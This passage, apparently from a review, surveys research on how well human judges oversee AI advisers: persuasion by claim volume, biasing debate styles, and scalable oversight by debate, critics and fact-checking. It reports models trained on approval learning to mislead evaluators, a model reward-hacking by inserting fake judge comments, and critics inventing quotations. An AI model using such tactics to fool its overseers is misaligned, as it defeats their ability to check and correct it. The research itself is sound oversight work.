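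Liu and colleagues think people learned to discount the AI after noticing that it was unreliable. To test this, they looked for questions on which someone remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while the AI argued for the wrong one. After this happened with Claude, people agreed with it 61% of the time, down from 73%. The researchers found no such drop with human advisers.

This kind of learning requires the judge to know some of the answers. If the grid company's AI is right about everything the engineers can check and wrong only about the simulation, they will learn from experience to trust it.

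### Explanations for false headlines

An AI can also mislead people with a single message. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people each rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from OpenAI's GPT-3 and could revise their answer. Half the participants saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", and the rest also saw a short explanation. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

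Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation led people to give the wrong labels more weight, increasing these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and it does not show that lies are inherently more convincing. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. Honest explanations often confirm what people already think, so they have less room to change ratings. The published version has a more careful title, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*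 (2025).

At least one example in the 2024 version has its labels reversed. It marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange. The item belongs to the trivia set, and the mistake may be only in the illustration, but it shows how easily errors can enter an answer key.

The researchers also tested whether people noticed bad logic. They called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the AI's verdict. In one invalid explanation, the AI supported a headline about the broadcaster Newsmax's plans to expand on the grounds that Newsmax had backed Donald Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Newsmax could have done both without planning to expand.

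People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid (*p* = 0.02). For true headlines, invalid logic made no detectable difference. So people noticed some flaws in reasoning, at least when they could see every step. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines that came with deceptive explanations, though they may have overestimated their knowledge.

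### The number of claims

Two much larger studies suggest that an AI persuades people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. The AI argued for a position using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or providing facts and evidence.

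Using facts and evidence worked best, raising agreement by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers just told the AI to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

Political positions can't be marked right or wrong, but Hackenburg and colleagues could check the factual claims the AI made to support them. The training and prompting methods that made the AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. If listeners had reliably spotted false claims and held them against the AI, making more of them should have reduced its persuasiveness. Any such reduction was too small to outweigh whatever else had made the AI more convincing.

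The second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people by analysing 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Conversations with an AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for conversations with professional fundraisers.

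The researchers then made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length. Its messages went from nearly 300 words, sent almost instantly, to about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its advantage over the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching, disappeared.

The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. According to the published figures, the coached debaters made only about five checkable claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made twelve. Slowing the AI also gave people more time to think of objections. Still, across the groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

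People had little idea when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated (*r* = 0.05) to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot.

When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This decline matters less for warnings, which overseers may have to act on within days.

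### Why quantity misleads a judge who cannot check

A long list of facts seems like strong evidence, and sometimes it is. Bayes' rule shows when it should change a judge's mind. If the odds are the probability that a conclusion is true divided by the probability that it is false, then

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing these claims if the conclusion is true) / (chance of hearing them if it is false).

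Suppose a judge starts out 50% confident in a conclusion and thinks each claim is 1.1 times as likely to appear if the conclusion is true as if it is false. If the judge treats the claims as independent, twelve of them multiply the odds by 1.1¹², or about 3, which raises the judge's confidence to 76%. With 37 claims, it reaches 97%. Real people change their minds much less, but a judge who reasons this way will be more convinced by a longer list even if each item is weak.

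The figure of 1.1 is wrong. If an AI can produce 37 plausible claims for either conclusion, a judge is just as likely to hear 37 when the conclusion is false as when it is true. The length of the list then shows only how good the AI is at producing claims, so the ratio is 1 and the judge should stay at 50%.

The number of arguments may be a better guide to the truth with human advisers than with AI, because people defending a false position can run out of plausible things to say. An AI that invents evidence need never run out, and one that uses only true claims can draw on a huge store of facts to find those that support its case. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why making more claims was more persuasive. People may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, each claim may persuade them a little more, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that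 a particular listener finds convincing.

A grid company's AI could list 40 real faults found in new control software and leave out that the supplier has since fixed them all. Engineers who checked each fault would become more confident in a false warning. They would need to know what the AI had omitted, which an opposing adviser could tell them.

### The case that people weigh arguments

Some psychologists think people are much harder to fool than these results suggest. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that if listeners were easy to mislead, they would gain little from listening and would eventually stop. He therefore expects people to be reasonably good at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Costello and colleagues point out that this ability would give true claims an advantage, because they usually have more and better evidence behind them. It could also explain why advertising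 and propaganda often fail to change people's minds.

Several findings fit this view. People believed false headlines less when the explanation did not support the verdict, and quiz takers grew warier of an AI that kept arguing for wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues' judges also moved further towards right answers than towards wrong ones. However, their adviser's errors were unintentional and it often contradicted itself, whereas the AI models in the conspiracy experiments were instructed to make the best case they could.

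Evidence can also persuade people who believe conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to their reasons. Their belief in the theory fell and stayed lower. According to the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, later research found that the effect came mainly from the facts in the AI's replies, and that it also occurred when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

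These findings are compatible with the failures to detect lies, because a good argument is not necessarily a true one. A careful listener can notice that a conclusion does not follow from the reasons, or that an adviser has contradicted itself. But the listener needs some independent knowledge of the subject to reject an invented statistic, because nothing in its wording shows that it is invented. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, as one would expect if they were accepting its facts without checking them.

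Mercier's argument also depends on listeners finding out, at least sometimes, that someone has misled them. Quiz takers could do this when they knew the answer. The grid company's engineers would never find out that a warning was false if they heeded it and kept the old software.

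## What moves judges besides the evidence

A judge who cannot check a claim may rely on how the adviser presents it, such as how long the message is, how expert it sounds or whether it comes first. These features are poor evidence that a claim is true, because an adviser can give a false claim the same length, tone and position as a true one.

### Biasing styles in a debate

In a debate, the opponent can at least point out that a speech is padded or illogical. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such speeches still sway judges. (A different team ran the quiz experiment.) Each of 369 people recruited through Prolific judged one debate about a short detective story with a known culprit. One AI adviser accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many earlier readers had thought guilty. The judges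 had not read the story, and the researchers told the advisers not to invent facts.

In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The thief is a guest whose pointed heels left marks in the carpet. The innocent suspect is a colonel whose baggy suit has pockets large enough to hide a necklace.

In most debates, one adviser used a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. The four styles were building the whole case around facts from the opening speech, padding the case with extra detail, reasoning fallaciously, and using technical-sounding jargon. The adviser with the true accusation used the style in about half of these debates, and its opponent used it in the rest.

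The styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The first speaker won 67% of verdicts when it used a style and 50% when its opponent did, and the 8.6-point effect is half that difference. The published totals imply that judges identified the culprit about 60% of the time when the truthful side used a style and about 43% when the other side did.

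The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding. None was statistically significant on its own, since only about 75 people judged each style. The experiment therefore shows that presentation matters in a debate, but not which style matters most.

However, in debates where neither side used a special style, the first speaker won 71% of the verdicts, slightly more than when the first speaker used one. The styles may have helped only the second speaker, but just 72 people judged these debates, so chance could also explain the result.

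The 8.6 points come from debates selected for their effect on AI judges, so they do not show how often ordinary AI arguments mislead people. Before recruiting participants, the researchers tried each debate on six AI judges. They kept a version only if the style won over at least one AI judge and put none off, and otherwise generated a new one. Like Khan and colleagues' choice of the most persuasive drafts, this optimizes for persuasion less strongly than training advisers to win, so 8.6 points is not an upper limit either.

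Judges identified the culprit in 51% of debates without the styles and 52% of debates with them, little better than chance. Both sides used the styles equally often, so the styles did not lower overall accuracy. They would lower it if advisers making false claims used them more often than advisers making true ones.

### Speaking order

Judges were right 63% of the time when the adviser accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage of speaking first, and say their design balanced the order of speakers.

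However, they balanced the order of the accusations across only four stories and never changed it within a story. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the two stories where the true accusation came first, and 51% and 29% on the two where it came second. The latter two stories may simply have been harder.

The AI judges' verdicts are weak evidence that the second pair of stories was not harder. In the plain debates, the six AI judges picked the culprit in 5 of 12 verdicts on the first pair and 8 of 12 on the second. But people and AI models may find different stories difficult. Running every story in both orders would settle the question.

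An organisation can easily show half its judges the arguments in one order and half in the other, even before it knows whether speaking first is an advantage. This would matter for the grid company, whose engineers would normally hear the AI's warning before any reply to it. If speaking first is an advantage, that order favours the warning whether or not it is true.

### Noticing the style

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias in the debate. Only 30% of those who had read a debate with a biasing style correctly said which side had used it, and 11% identified the style. Judges reported some bias in 55% of these debates, but also in 49% of the plain ones.

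Judges who correctly identified which side used the style had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Recognising the style may have helped them resist it. But they answered these questions after voting, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have just rejected.

These judges were no better than the others at finding the culprit (52% right compared with 51%). This makes sense because the truthful adviser used the biasing style in about half of the debates, so a judge who distrusted every padded speech would reject some true claims.

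Experience did not help either. Judges who said they knew the particular bias were just as likely to follow it as those who did not. Judges who were very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for the others, although that difference was only just significant.

Judges who based their verdicts on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges who gave reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether it helps to direct judges towards such evidence. Most of the gap in accuracy came from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. The heel marks in that story pointed to the thief, so a judge who found them convincing had nearly solved the case. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the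 rest.

The researchers also suggest a checklist that makes judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before they vote. Legal scholars have proposed similar aids for courts. A checklist could help judges who overlook an argument, but the grid engineers could not complete the evidence section if they did not understand the simulation.

### A friendly tone

An AI's manner can also affect how much people believe it when it is their only adviser. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar studied 477 people who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational tone. People found the information more credible when the tone was more conversational.

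One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University). Liao and Sundar think a conversational manner makes people forget their usual doubts about machines, such as the belief that machines lack intuition and cannot detect emotions.

All the information in the experiment was false, so it cannot show whether a friendly tone makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones. The tone may instead make them believe both more readily. That would harm a judge whose adviser was often wrong, but it might help one who was too suspicious of a reliable adviser.

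The researchers also gave some participants a way to verify the answer. One group saw only an icon warning of possible errors, another had to click a button to check the answer, and a third could choose whether to click. The icon alone did not reduce trust, but people who clicked a button found the information less credible. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked, and those who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with. The experiment also can't show whether the button helped people spot errors or just made them doubt everything.

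### Longer explanations

Length affects judges in a similar way. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read an AI model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. Each person saw 40 questions, either exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, or trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

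The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer being correct, which users don't normally see. They measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

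| Model and questions | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's confidence in the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models therefore had information about their own reliability that was missing from their explanations. On the exam questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The size of this error partly reflects the choice of questions, because the researchers included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered only about half of them correctly.

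In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Long ones had a median of between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People were most confident after long explanations and least confident when they saw no reasons. But they were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (an AUC of 0.54) than with no reasons (0.57).

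People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

This did not make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Someone who knows that an adviser is probably wrong still doesn't know which of the other three options is right. In the first versions of the task, people agreed with the model most of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right less often than it was.

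An overseer deciding how seriously to take a warning might gain more from hearing the AI's doubts, because they bear directly on that decision. For the grid company, an honest "I am not sure" could be more useful than another ten pages about the simulation. The AI's stated confidence would help only if its confidence were a good guide to its accuracy and it reported that confidence truthfully, since an AI that wanted to persuade the engineers could say "I am sure" every time.

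### Whether judges know when they are unreliable

People who are easily misled would do less harm if they knew when to doubt their verdicts. In Carro and colleagues' debates about technology, confident verdicts were somewhat more accurate than verdicts overall.

Confident judges were not reliable in the detective debates. Of the 369 judges, 107 rated their confidence at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, and fewer than half of those 107 were right. When one side used a biasing style, the odds that a judge had voted for that side rose by an estimated 19% for each additional point of confidence, although this result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048).

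A judge's confidence is useful when it depends on evidence that separates true claims from false ones, which verified quotes from a story can provide. Confidence that comes from an explanation's length or tone will be just as high when the explanation is wrong. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

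An organisation could test its judges on questions with known answers before relying on their confidence. But a good result would apply only to similar questions and similar AIs. Judges who had learned when to trust one AI might become overconfident with a newer one whose mistakes were more convincing.

### Training an adviser on approval

Developers can unintentionally train an AI to make its mistakes more convincing. If they reward it for answers that people approve of, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it can improve its score by being right more often or by seeming right more often. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured which of these happened.

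The researchers trained small language models on two tasks: answering questions from QuALITY and arguing for the answer, and writing programs to solve set problems. Nobody told the models to deceive. People were too slow to score every answer during training, so the researchers used automatic substitutes for human approval.

For the story questions, one substitute imitated the verdicts that Khan and colleagues' judges had given on similar arguments, and another imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, the researchers noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

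People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the whole text. For the programs, ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before → after |
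|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, imitated verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, imitated chatbot users | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved of the models' answers more, but the answers were hardly more correct. In programming, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount, which would happen if nearly all the extra approval went to programs that did not work. In the first row, judges ended up wrong more often than right, which is worse than guessing.

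On the stories, the trained models chose misleading passages, invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. Contradictions had been one of the few signs of error that Recchia and colleagues' judges could use. The trained models' faulty programs were harder to read, so judges relied more on tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test its judge had written but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier model's attempt.

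Judges also became more confident in wrong answers. On the stories, they more often accepted wrong answers with complete certainty. On the programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers know how easy it is to miss a bug.

Several checks support the finding. Most judges made more errors after the models were trained, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. People judging programs spent slightly longer on those from the trained models and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, the models improved at the task and their remaining errors misled people far less, so the fault lay in what the original training rewarded.

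The experiment was limited to two tasks and small models that are now several generations old. Judges had only three minutes for a QuALITY story, and a reader with half an hour would have caught many of the errors. The programming reward also copied the judges' method of checking, which made it easy for the model to learn what they would miss. The experiment did not vary the judges' skill or the time they had.

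If developers trained the grid company's AI on its overseers' approval, it could learn to give the warnings they found most convincing, or not to mention dangers they did not want to hear about. It could learn to do either without understanding that it was misleading anyone. Wen and colleagues did not test warnings.

### Training an adviser by debate

Training the adviser against an opponent might correct this, because an adviser that relied on empty persuasion could lose to an opponent that exposed it. Researchers have tested this idea only with AI judges.

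*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports an experiment in which an AI judge answered QuALITY questions without seeing the stories they were about. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had tuned on human verdicts from the two earlier studies of debate and consultancy on these stories. After they trained a small model to win debates, the judge was about four percentage points more accurate (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no similar gain.

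The trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The trained consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quotes in its second speech repeated ones from its first. Debaters that did well with the trained AI judge also did well with a different one. This was much less true of consultants, which may have learned what appealed to one particular judge.

Most of the benefit of debate seemed to come from hearing both sides, whereas Irving and colleagues had expected it to come from refuting lies. The AI judge was right in 68% of cases with one consultant, 75% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 77% with a debate. The debaters' replies to each other therefore added little.

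In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. The judge was a smaller, less capable model that did not change during training. The model being trained produced a solution, and in the debate version a second copy of it tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong.

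Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy held after it peaked. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

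Keeping accuracy from falling matters more than gaining the two extra points. Developers without an answer key cannot tell when a model has started to fool its judge, so they would not know when to stop training.

But the critic could also fool the judge. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer criticisms until it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to limit its criticisms to 150 words, and they believe that training by debate will normally go wrong without a limit like this. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed errors that did not exist. Letting the first model reply helped offset the judge's weakness.

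Instructions to be honest did not prevent this. The researchers told one version of the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them. Late in training, it rarely confirmed that a correct solution was right.

In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic increasingly exploited the AI judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think their own results were better because Wells's team used a model that could already solve most of the problems, and so restricted the model's reasoning. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the difficulty of the problems.

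Long criticisms might unduly sway human judges too. Padding had the largest estimated effect in the detective debates, and in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, extra length raised people's confidence. A word limit would reduce that risk, but it would also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error, and 150 words might not be enough to make the case for a blackout warning.

Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic using known answers, rewarding it whenever the judge reached the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although a separate test showed that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Recognising an error was easier for it than convincing a weaker judge that the error existed. The grid company's AI could have the same difficulty even if its warning were true and it had every reason to be honest.

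## Giving the judge something to check

A judge who cannot assess a whole argument may still be able to test part of it, such as one step, one source or one alleged flaw. The grid company's engineers cannot follow the blackout simulation, but they can look up the capacity of a power line that the AI mentions. Certified quotes gave judges in the story debates something to check. People who clicked a button to verify a chatbot's false health advice found it less credible. A check helps only if it is likely to give different results for true and false claims.

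### Researching a long answer online

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave judges more time and let them look things up. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, paying $17.50 a question. The questions covered surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban. Judges first gave a probability for each answer, then read a step-by-step answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems, and gave a final probability.

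Half of the judges also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The two options differed by a single word, and according to GPT-4's answer, one word meant "cry" and the other "scream". The guidance listed looking up these two words as the first step and gave the grammar a lower priority. Judges could look up the words without knowing any Lojban, so the guidance gave them a simple way to check part of the answer.

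But the guidance did not improve accuracy. Judges scored 73% with it and 74% without it. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%. A judge who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

The scores of the ten people without AI varied much more, from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 judges in the main experiment. Seeing GPT-4's answer may have moved the scores of both strong and weak researchers closer to GPT-4's own, though ten people are too few to be sure.

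Judges were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that judges became more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims. But a wrong answer can contain many true claims. Suppose one has ten claims and only one is false. A judge who looks up five at random has an even chance of missing the false one, so five confirmations should only double the odds that the answer is right. If the judge instead looks up the five that are easiest to find, and the false claim is never among them, the confirmations should not change the odds.

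The guidance may even have done some harm. Judges who had it moved less towards GPT-4's right answers than judges who didn't, and just as far towards its wrong ones. Among the first 67 judges, those with guidance were significantly less accurate (72% compared with 74%). The difference disappeared among the other 39, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Experts thought that only about 40% of the research questions were likely to help, although every wrong answer came with at least one useful question. The guidance on where to look for GPT-4's mistakes came from GPT-4 itself, which may have been unable to locate them.

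### Explanations and source passages

An AI can also show judges its sources and leave the conclusion to them. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with giving an explanation. Eighty people each judged 20 factual claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players used Wikipedia to write statements that would fool other people. Some judges saw ten Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search program. Others saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

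The table shows the share of claims that people judged correctly. The last two columns split the claims by whether ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right verdict, even for people who did not see that explanation.

| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
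| An explanation for each verdict | – | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | – | 87% | 43% |

Explanations and passages gave almost the same overall accuracy, and explanations took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But people who read explanations accepted about two-thirds of the wrong ones, which had little effect on their overall accuracy because wrong explanations were fairly rare. If people kept judging the same way, explanations would give higher average accuracy than passages whenever the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. An organisation that measured only average accuracy would therefore prefer explanations as its AI improved, even if people still accepted most of the remaining errors.

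One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT repeated that he ranked third when asked to argue for the claim, but said he ranked fifth when asked to argue against it. Someone with only these two explanations has to guess which number is correct, whereas a passage giving the actual ranking would settle it.

People who overruled a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues found the same when judges questioned GPT-3.5. A search for passages can miss relevant evidence. The ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on the rest.

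*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger test by Google DeepMind researchers, using a stronger AI. People checked sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models had given to users. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone, who could also search the web.

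The fact-checker answered each question 50 times and took the most common answer as its verdict. Its confidence was the share of answers that agreed with that verdict. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Jain and colleagues therefore tested different kinds of help on these sentences, with about 70 people for each kind.

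Showing people the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged incorrectly, accuracy was 64% with this help and 62% without it. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when the AI was right, but significantly less accurate than people without help when it was wrong. Showing people two full AI reports arguing for opposite verdicts made no detectable difference, perhaps because people ignored them.

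Jain and colleagues used a majority vote of people with quotations for these 280 sentences and left the others to the AI. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%. They chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences, which probably inflates the result a little. The method also depends on the AI being less consistent when it is wrong. If the AI gave the same wrong answer 50 times, it would seem certain, and no person would review that answer.

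Quotations stopped helping once people had practice. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with the same pool of people, accuracy without help had risen from 75% to 83% across all the sentences. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing people the AI's full report with its confidence lowered it. Quotations may mainly help inexperienced people who would otherwise search badly. The grid engineers are already good at finding documents about their own equipment, so they might gain little from an AI that finds more of them.

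### Asking an AI to find flaws

An AI critic can show reviewers where to look in work too long to check completely. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticize text summaries, and found that the criticisms helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer programs, using a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT.

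One program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that someone could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name, such as "/safedir-private". A reviewer who had missed the problem can confirm it in seconds by asking the program to open a file in that folder.

To train and test CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, typically with five years' experience in the programming language, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than these reviewers did. For programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors compared reviews without knowing who had written them, and preferred CriticGPT's to a person's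 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer reviews tended to contain more of these false alarms as well as more real bugs. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or add to them, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. They often deleted comments but less often added any, so they contributed mainly by filtering what the AI had found.

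Both test sets contained only programs with known bugs, so they do not show how often a critic would lead someone to reject a program that works. Suppose 5% of programs have a serious bug, and a critic catches 80% of those bugs but also reports a serious bug in 30% of the other programs. In 1,000 programs it would raise 40 true alarms and 285 false ones, so only 12% of its alarms would be real. A reviewer who can test each alleged bug can discard the false alarms, but one who cannot must either reject hundreds of good programs or ignore the critic.

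The fact-checking experiments are a partial guide to what people do when they can't easily test an AI's reasons. In those experiments, seeing the AI's reasoning along with its verdict helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. A critic is therefore most useful when it names a flaw the reviewer can reproduce. For example, if the grid company's AI said the new software crashes when two substations send a signal at the same moment, the engineers could try that on a test system.

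### How much a passed check proves

Checking one detail of an answer proves less than checking all of it, and *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) calculates how much less. The paper adapts the theory of interactive proofs, developed by computer scientists in the 1980s, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. The classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly, so Zhang and colleagues modify it to allow for a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

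Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person does correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. In the worst case, a false claim always passes when the person does the check wrongly. The chance that it passes one check is then at most

1 − *c* + *c* × *q*.

If the judge accepts a claim only after it passes every check, the chance of accepting a false one is at most this figure raised to the power of the number of checks. For example, if *q* is 50% and *c* is 90%, a false claim passes one check at most 55% of the time, and all five of five checks at most about 5% of the time.

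This multiplication works if the errors are independent. Zhang and colleagues need only the slightly weaker condition that the 55% limit holds for every check, whatever happened in the earlier ones. Suppose instead that one reviewer in ten has misunderstood the procedure and passes everything, while the other nine never make a mistake. A single check still passes a false claim 55% of the time, but repeating it helps much less.

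| Number of checks | False claims accepted if errors are independent | False claims accepted if one reviewer in ten passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 10.1% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

After a false claim has passed five checks, there is a 78% chance that the reviewer is the one who passes everything, and an 89% chance that the claim will pass a sixth check. The grid engineers would have the same problem if they tested the blackout simulation ten times with data from one faulty sensor.

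Extra checks also make it harder for a true claim to pass. If a reviewer's mistake can make a true claim fail, the claim is guaranteed only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of passing five checks and a 12% chance of passing twenty, even when the AI answers every question properly. These figures would be lower still if the AI sometimes failed to supply the right details.

Some claims suit this method far better than others. Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two tables of numbers, each with 20 rows and 20 columns. Redoing the work takes 8,000 multiplications. The mathematician Rusins Freivalds published a faster check in 1977. The reviewer tosses a coin for each column of the AI's result, adds up the columns that come up heads, and uses the original tables to work out what the totals should be. This takes at most 1,200 multiplications. If any number in the result is wrong, the totals disagree at least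 half the time.

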